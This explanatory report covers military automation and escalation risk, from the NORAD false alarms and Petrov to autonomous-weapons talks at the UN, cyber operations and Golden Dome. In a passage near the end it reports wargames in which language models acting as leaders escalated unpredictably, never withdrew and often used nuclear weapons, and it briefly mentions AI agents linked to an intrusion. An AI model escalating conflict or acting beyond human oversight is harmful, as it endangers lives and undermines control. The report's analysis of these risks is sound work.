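In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. The department had not released one by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The American military had also revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select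 or strike targets autonomously. Patriot's automatic mode does both, so the statement can be accurate only if the official did not count such older automation as AI.

Congress may add firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would require a means for operators to intervene and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of reports on failures and near misses. The targeting records would help investigators trace a mistaken shot back to a setting, and the near-miss reports would show how often crews catch the system's errors. The draft was not yet law when the Arms Control Association described it in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

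Practice falls short of written policy. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent them all, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody will find out that the conditions behind an advance decision have changed.

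### The United Nations talks

States have negotiated for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states generally decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

In September 2026 the United States and Russia had several safeguards removed from a draft text, according to a Washington Post report that IANS relays. One would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack, and others concerned predictability and reliability. Human Rights Watch reported that the text also lost provisions on explaining and tracing a system's decisions. The text still described human judgement and control as necessary for complying with international law.

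The rule on reviewing targets would have mattered most for planned strikes, where people have time to look. When a missile leaves a crew six seconds to respond, review would amount to a hurried button press unless the rule made an exception. Traceability would be more useful in air defence, because investigators could use it after the event to find out who set the criteria.

The states met again in November. On the 21st, after negotiating overnight, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Nearly 100 states had pushed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The UN Secretary-General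 had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before in a General Assembly committee. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest, including most air defence. Until states agree on new rules, the existing law of armed conflict applies, including the duties to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take feasible precautions. A crew with six seconds to decide is limited in the precautions it can take, but the people who wrote its software and orders months earlier did not face that time limit.

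### Oversight duties in cyber defence

CSIS notes that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 exempted cyber capabilities from its review, and the 2023 version also leaves them out. The directive does not apply to ordinary companies either.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The act does not apply to systems used solely for military or national security purposes. Its introductory text also excludes components used only for cyber security, so a program that closes security alerts at a power company would usually fall outside the requirement.

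EU data protection law gives people some protection, with exceptions, from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Freezing someone's bank account for weeks might qualify, but locking a work account for an hour probably would not.

The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive on cyber security comes closer to regulating the earlier decisions. Managers of the organisations it covers must approve the measures against cyber risk and oversee how staff carry them out, and states must be able to hold those managers liable for breaches of the rules. No one has to approve each lockout, but a manager who lets software disable accounts at night, with nobody on duty to restore them, may be held responsible for it.

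## False warnings and escalation between states

When security software wrongly locks an account, the harm usually stays inside one organisation. A false alert between armed states can do more damage because the other state may react to the first state's response. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or reach of a conflict, for example through more destructive weapons, new targets or new participants. It is inadvertent when a government acts without expecting the other side to see the action as a reason to go further.

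### From a wrong alert to a wider conflict

The path has four steps:

1. A sensor or program reports an attack that is not happening.
2. A crew, a commander or software responds by firing, by disrupting a foreign network, or by preparing forces to survive an attack.
3. The other side sees the response but not the false alert behind it, so it may take the response for an unprovoked attack or the start of one.
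4. The other side has just as little time to judge, and replies.

Most mistakes escalate no further than the second or third step. The shootdowns of Iran Air 655 and PS752 killed 466 people, but neither led to a wider war.

The risk that a false alert leads to fighting depends heavily on what else is happening at the time. Suppose a false alert has a 10% chance of prompting a visible response, the other side has a 10% chance of misreading that response, and a side that misreads it has a 10% chance of replying with force. One false alert in 1,000 would then lead to fighting. If a crisis raised each chance to 50%, one in eight would.

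### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, watches for missile attacks. Hart and Goldwater (1980) described its procedures in a report to the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites looked for the heat of missile engines, and ground radars then looked for the missiles. The two kinds of sensor relied on different physical effects, so they were unlikely to make the same mistake.

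An intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could take much less. The president would have only part of that time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that part at three to seven minutes, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

Duty officers at four command posts discussed doubtful signals by telephone. In the 18 months to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences, about seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four signals each led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior officers. None led to a "missile attack conference", which would have brought in the president. None of the signals in this period came from an actual attack.

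On 9 November 1979, screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to a later National Security Archive release. The data came from test software that simulated an attack, and it had somehow reached the live display. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern matched an all-out attack, unlike earlier false warnings.

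Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed the attack. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was turned down for lack of money.

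The false missile alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Defence Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter a chronology of the event in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, saw the false data first.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
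| Less than 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles; its duty officer calls a conference |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already landed; the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

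The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, and NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off, because its procedures called for takeoff during a threat assessment conference.

The fault was in a 46-cent chip in equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. These messages normally reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending. Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June while trying to find it, and that SAC's crews started their engines again.

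The night-time telephone call that Brzezinski described probably came during the June alarm. His military assistant told him that 250 missiles were coming, then 2,200, and finally that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the rising numbers fit June better. So does a note, quoted in the Archive's later release, in which the assistant described monitoring the conference call "last night".

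### How much protection the independent check gave

Suppose that satellites raise 78 false warnings a year and radars raise two, at random, and that officers treat a satellite warning and a radar warning as confirmation if they come within ten minutes of each other. False confirmation would then occur about once in 170 years. This calculation assumes that the two sensors have no common cause of error. If both feed one faulty computer, several screens can show the same false warning.

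Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data and prevented any irreversible step. The Government Accountability Office testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true if "premature reactions" means steps well short of a nuclear launch, such as sending bombers into the air.

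According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officials were too confident in their safeguards. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false alarm, or relations had been worse, officers might have gone further. The sensors would have detected a test launch, which would have weakened the best evidence that the alarm was false.

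The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Journalists later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and respond in kind, causing a chain reaction. An official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

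NORAD changed its routine messages so that they no longer resembled attack reports, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC's duty officer now normally had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting the bombers. This check made a response to a false warning less likely but used some of the time the bombers had to escape. Brown also told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one.

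### What Stanislav Petrov did in 1983

The account of the best-known Soviet false alarm relies heavily on the memories of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, because no comparable official record is public. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a command centre near Moscow. According to Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" and the computer gave the warning a rating of "high reliability". The computer eventually reported five American missiles.

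Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars would have detected real missiles some minutes later, but according to Physics Today they showed nothing unusual. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust.

His reasoning was good, but it would not have caught every false alarm. The simulated attack of 1979 had hundreds of missiles, as an officer with his training would have expected of a real one.

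NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the popular view that Petrov's decision may have prevented nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button" because of this warning. Petrov was several levels below the leadership, and the computer automatically sent its alert up the chain of command. Podvig says that even if the leaders had believed the alert, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made a launch order possible, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing.

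Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, disagreed. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him saying that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. He and Podvig disagree about whether frightened leaders would have followed the procedures Podvig describes. Podvig has stronger evidence about how the system was meant to work, while Blair's concern is harder to test. Chatham House takes the middle position that Petrov's report may have prevented the preliminary command. That would have been valuable even if no launch was imminent, because American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing.

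The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if nuclear weapons had exploded and it had lost contact with the leadership. It gave a few officers in a bunker a dangerous amount of power. But it may also have reduced the pressure to launch missiles on a warning, because leaders could expect retaliation even if they waited and were killed.

### Solar Sunrise, 1998

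In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US military systems while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise. They traced some of the activity through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The timing and the route made officials suspect the Iraqi government, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

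The intruders were two teenagers in California, guided by an older teenager in Israel. The Air Force notified the FBI on 3 February, and agents searched the Californians' homes on 25 February (Freeh, 1998, *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC*). Both confessed. Deputy Defence Secretary John Hamre said that after about a week officials thought the intruders were probably hackers, but could not be sure because of the foreign connection (Kozaryn, 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*).

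The Emirates route was weaker evidence of Iraqi involvement than it seemed. If officials had initially thought there was a 5% chance that Iraq was responsible, and Iraqi agents were five times as likely as other intruders to use this route, their estimate should have risen to about 21%. The military build-up made the intrusions more alarming but did not show that Iraq was behind them.

### Why finding the attacker takes longer than stopping the attack

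To contain an intrusion, a security team needs to know which of its own machines or accounts the attacker is using. Attribution, or establishing who is responsible, requires investigators to trace the attack back through other people's machines. In Solar Sunrise, these included computers at universities and an internet company, and the investigators needed court orders or the owners' consent. After finding the person who carried out the attack, they might still have to establish whether a government had ordered it.

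Defenders can contain an intrusion before they know who is responsible. The Solar Sunrise intruders used a weakness that specialists had seen attackers exploit for about a year, and administrators could close it without knowing whether the intruders were in Baghdad or California. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

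Responses need more evidence the further they reach beyond the defender's network.

| Response | What the defender must know | Likely harm if the defender is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address or isolate a machine | Which connection or machine is dangerous | Staff or customers lose a service |
| Disrupt the attacker's server | Who owns it, what else it does and which country it is in | An innocent owner loses a service; that country may see an attack |
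| Retaliate against a state | Which government ordered the attack | The United States, for example, attacks a state that did nothing |

A strike on Iraq in 1998 would not have stopped any of the intrusions. Disrupting Emirnet might have stopped some of them, but it would also have cut off innocent users in the Emirates.

### Who may order a cyber attack in the United States

The president can order offensive cyber operations against other states, and can delegate some decisions to the defence secretary. A classified directive of 2018 widened that delegation for military operations, but the government has not published the full terms.

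On 12 August 2026, President Trump added a programme under which private companies can attack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. One official chosen by the attorney general and another by the secretary of homeland security must coordinate before approving any operation. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that amounts to a use of force under international law, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* (2026). Companies must post at least $1 million, which they can lose if they breach their contracts.

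The Free Press Journal's *President Trump Signs Memo Allowing Private Firms To Conduct Offensive Cyber Atacks* reports that the programme covers surveillance and "effects" operations, which can include destroying foreign systems. Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) notes that the programme does not let a company "hack back", or attack an intruder on its own initiative. The memorandum gave officials 60 days, until about 11 October, to settle the detailed procedures.

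*US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the programme excludes hackers directed by a state. This should reduce the risk of escalation, but officials can apply the exclusion only after they have identified who is behind the hackers. That can be difficult when a criminal group rents servers in a third country or works for a government part of the time. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about mistaken attribution and escalation. Companies can also propose operations, so those that hope for more work have a reason to overstate their confidence.

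### What wargames show about automation

Real cases of escalation between automated forces are scarce, so researchers use wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame with forces that included AI and uncrewed systems. Players showed resolve by changing how much autonomy the systems had, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation.

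The study also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising signals, especially an opponent's attempts to calm a crisis. This is plausible because a ship that slows down or turns away may be offering a way out, but software programmed only to assess threats would not check for that. RAND presents the work as exploratory. Without a matching game that used slower, crewed forces, it cannot show how much automation contributed to the escalation.

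CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled test. In early 2023, the Washington think tank ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. What they knew had no observable effect on their strategy, and they generally combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The result does not contradict RAND's, because players who know that a rival uses AI may still have time to think, which they may not have when their own weapons react within seconds. The trial could also have missed a small effect.

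Other researchers have let language models make the decisions. Stanford HAI describes a simulation in which all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The worst was the only one trained without human feedback. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategist Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence.

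Press reports differ on how often the models used nuclear weapons. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* says that battlefield nuclear weapons appeared in about 75% of games. Full strategic attacks were rare.

These results are a good reason not to put such models in charge of a crisis, but they do not predict how governments would behave. A model faces no consequences in a simulation, and the choices designers offer can influence how far it escalates. A 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues found differences between language models and human experts in the same kind of game. War on the Rocks has published a proposal to repeat such games many times under controlled conditions, which would help separate the effects of the model, the scenario and the rules.

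### The "flash war" argument

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. Some analysts fear a military equivalent, a "flash war", in which each side lets machines respond because people are too slow. The machines then react to one another in ways nobody tested, and each side's forces are fighting before its leaders understand the first mistake.

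In a simple model, whether a mistaken shot leads to such a war depends on r, the average number of hostile responses that each hostile act provokes. If r is below 1, the shot leads on average to 1/(1 − r) hostile acts, including the first. That is 5 when r is 0.8 and 20 when r is 0.95. If r is above 1, the exchange tends to grow until somebody intervenes or the weapons run out.

Whether an exchange of fire between automated systems grows depends on how they are permitted to respond, as well as how fast. Two systems that fire only at incoming missiles would soon stop, however fast they were, because neither attacks the other's launchers. Two systems with orders to strike back twice for every hit would keep going even if they were slow. Permission to attack the source of fire is therefore more dangerous than permission to intercept missiles, and speed adds to the danger by making it less likely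 that a person will interrupt a growing exchange.

The comparison with share trading has other weaknesses. Ships and aircraft need time to move, and weapons run out, whereas a trading program can place thousands of orders in a second. Leaders usually have time to reconsider before a local clash becomes a war. They also have reasons to be careful. For example, Harvard's Belfer Center expects senior American policymakers to limit autonomous weapons around Taiwan because of the risk of escalation. The comparison fits cyber operations better, since programs can act on thousands of machines within seconds.

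But one authority can halt trading for everyone on a stock exchange, and rival states have no such authority over them. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposes agreements between the United States and China to prevent dangerous incidents with uncrewed systems. Existing rules fit such systems badly. For example, a maritime rule requires lookouts, which a vessel without a crew cannot provide in the usual sense (Breaking Defense).

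### When interception reduces the pressure to retaliate

Automated defence can also prevent escalation. If it stops an attack, fewer people die, and leaders face less pressure to strike back at once. They can investigate who was responsible or settle for a limited response. A government that trusts its defences may be more willing to wait when a warning is doubtful.

Interception also requires less certainty than retaliation. Under the earlier threshold rule, if a missed missile is 50 times as harmful as a wasted interceptor, firing is justified when the chance of a real missile exceeds about 2%. If a mistaken retaliation is as harmful as failing to retaliate against a real attack, the threshold is 50%. Automated firing at the lower threshold is suitable only where the target is unlikely to be a friendly aircraft.

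The best evidence that interception can limit retaliation comes from Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024. In April, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them, President Joe Biden urged restraint, and Israel responded with a small strike. In October, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, more of which got through, and Israel's response was considerably larger. However, the wider conflict had also intensified between the two attacks, so interception may not explain the difference.

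In the war of June 2025, Israel struck first, and Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles in 12 days. Israeli defences stopped most of them, and about 30 people died in Israel. Without interception, the death toll and the pressure for harsher attacks would almost certainly have been higher. But leaders who expect their defences to limit the damage from retaliation may also find it easier to start a war.

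The end of that war supports the argument more clearly. On 23 June, Iran answered American bombing of its nuclear sites by firing 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Trump said defences had stopped 13 of them. Nobody was hurt, and Trump announced a ceasefire the same day. Iran had given advance warning, however, so it probably wanted to retaliate without forcing the United States to respond.

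In 2026 the United States and Israel were again at war with Iran. The fighting spread despite the use of interceptors. Iranian drones also entered Kuwait, where three American F-15Es went down in apparent friendly fire.

Defences can also create time pressure when interceptors run short. If a country has 300 interceptors, fires two at each missile and faces 40 missiles a day, it will run out in less than four days. Its leaders then have a reason to attack the enemy's launchers early, which widens the war.

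### Golden Dome and the first minutes of flight

In January 2025, Trump ordered plans for a missile shield over the United States, later called Golden Dome. The planned system includes interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. A missile in this phase is bright and relatively slow, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys.

The boost phase of an intercontinental missile lasts about three to five minutes. Suppose it lasts 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track the missile, and an interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach it. That leaves 15 seconds for a decision. If the boost phase lasts 240 seconds, 75 seconds remain. With only 15 seconds, nobody could consult the president, so somebody would have to authorise the interception beforehand.

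The system would also lose the check that worked in 1980. Ground radars would detect an intercontinental missile several minutes after the satellites, according to Hart and Goldwater, which would usually be too late to intercept it in the boost phase. More satellites could confirm that something was burning, but early in the flight they might not show whether it was an attack, a test or a space launch. A mistaken shot could destroy another country's rocket, and that country would have to decide whether an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

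Supporters can reply that destroying a missile early prevents far greater harm, and that later layers of defence would reduce the pressure on the president. Russia and China called the plan destabilising in May 2025. They have reason to fear that the United States could strike first and rely on its missile defences to stop the few surviving missiles. They could respond by building more missiles or preparing to launch theirs sooner, which would leave everyone less time to decide.

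### Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable statement.

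These promises are valuable because they rule out the most dangerous form of automation and give diplomats a basis for further agreements. But other states cannot easily verify them, and a person can approve a launch while relying almost entirely on a computer-generated report of an attack. People also controlled the decision in 1979 and 1980, and safety depended on their having sensor data that the faulty computer had not processed.

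The American promise is stronger than the one with China in that it also covers actions that inform the president. Neither specifies who must approve firing Golden Dome's interceptors, since destroying a missile in flight does not require a nuclear weapon.
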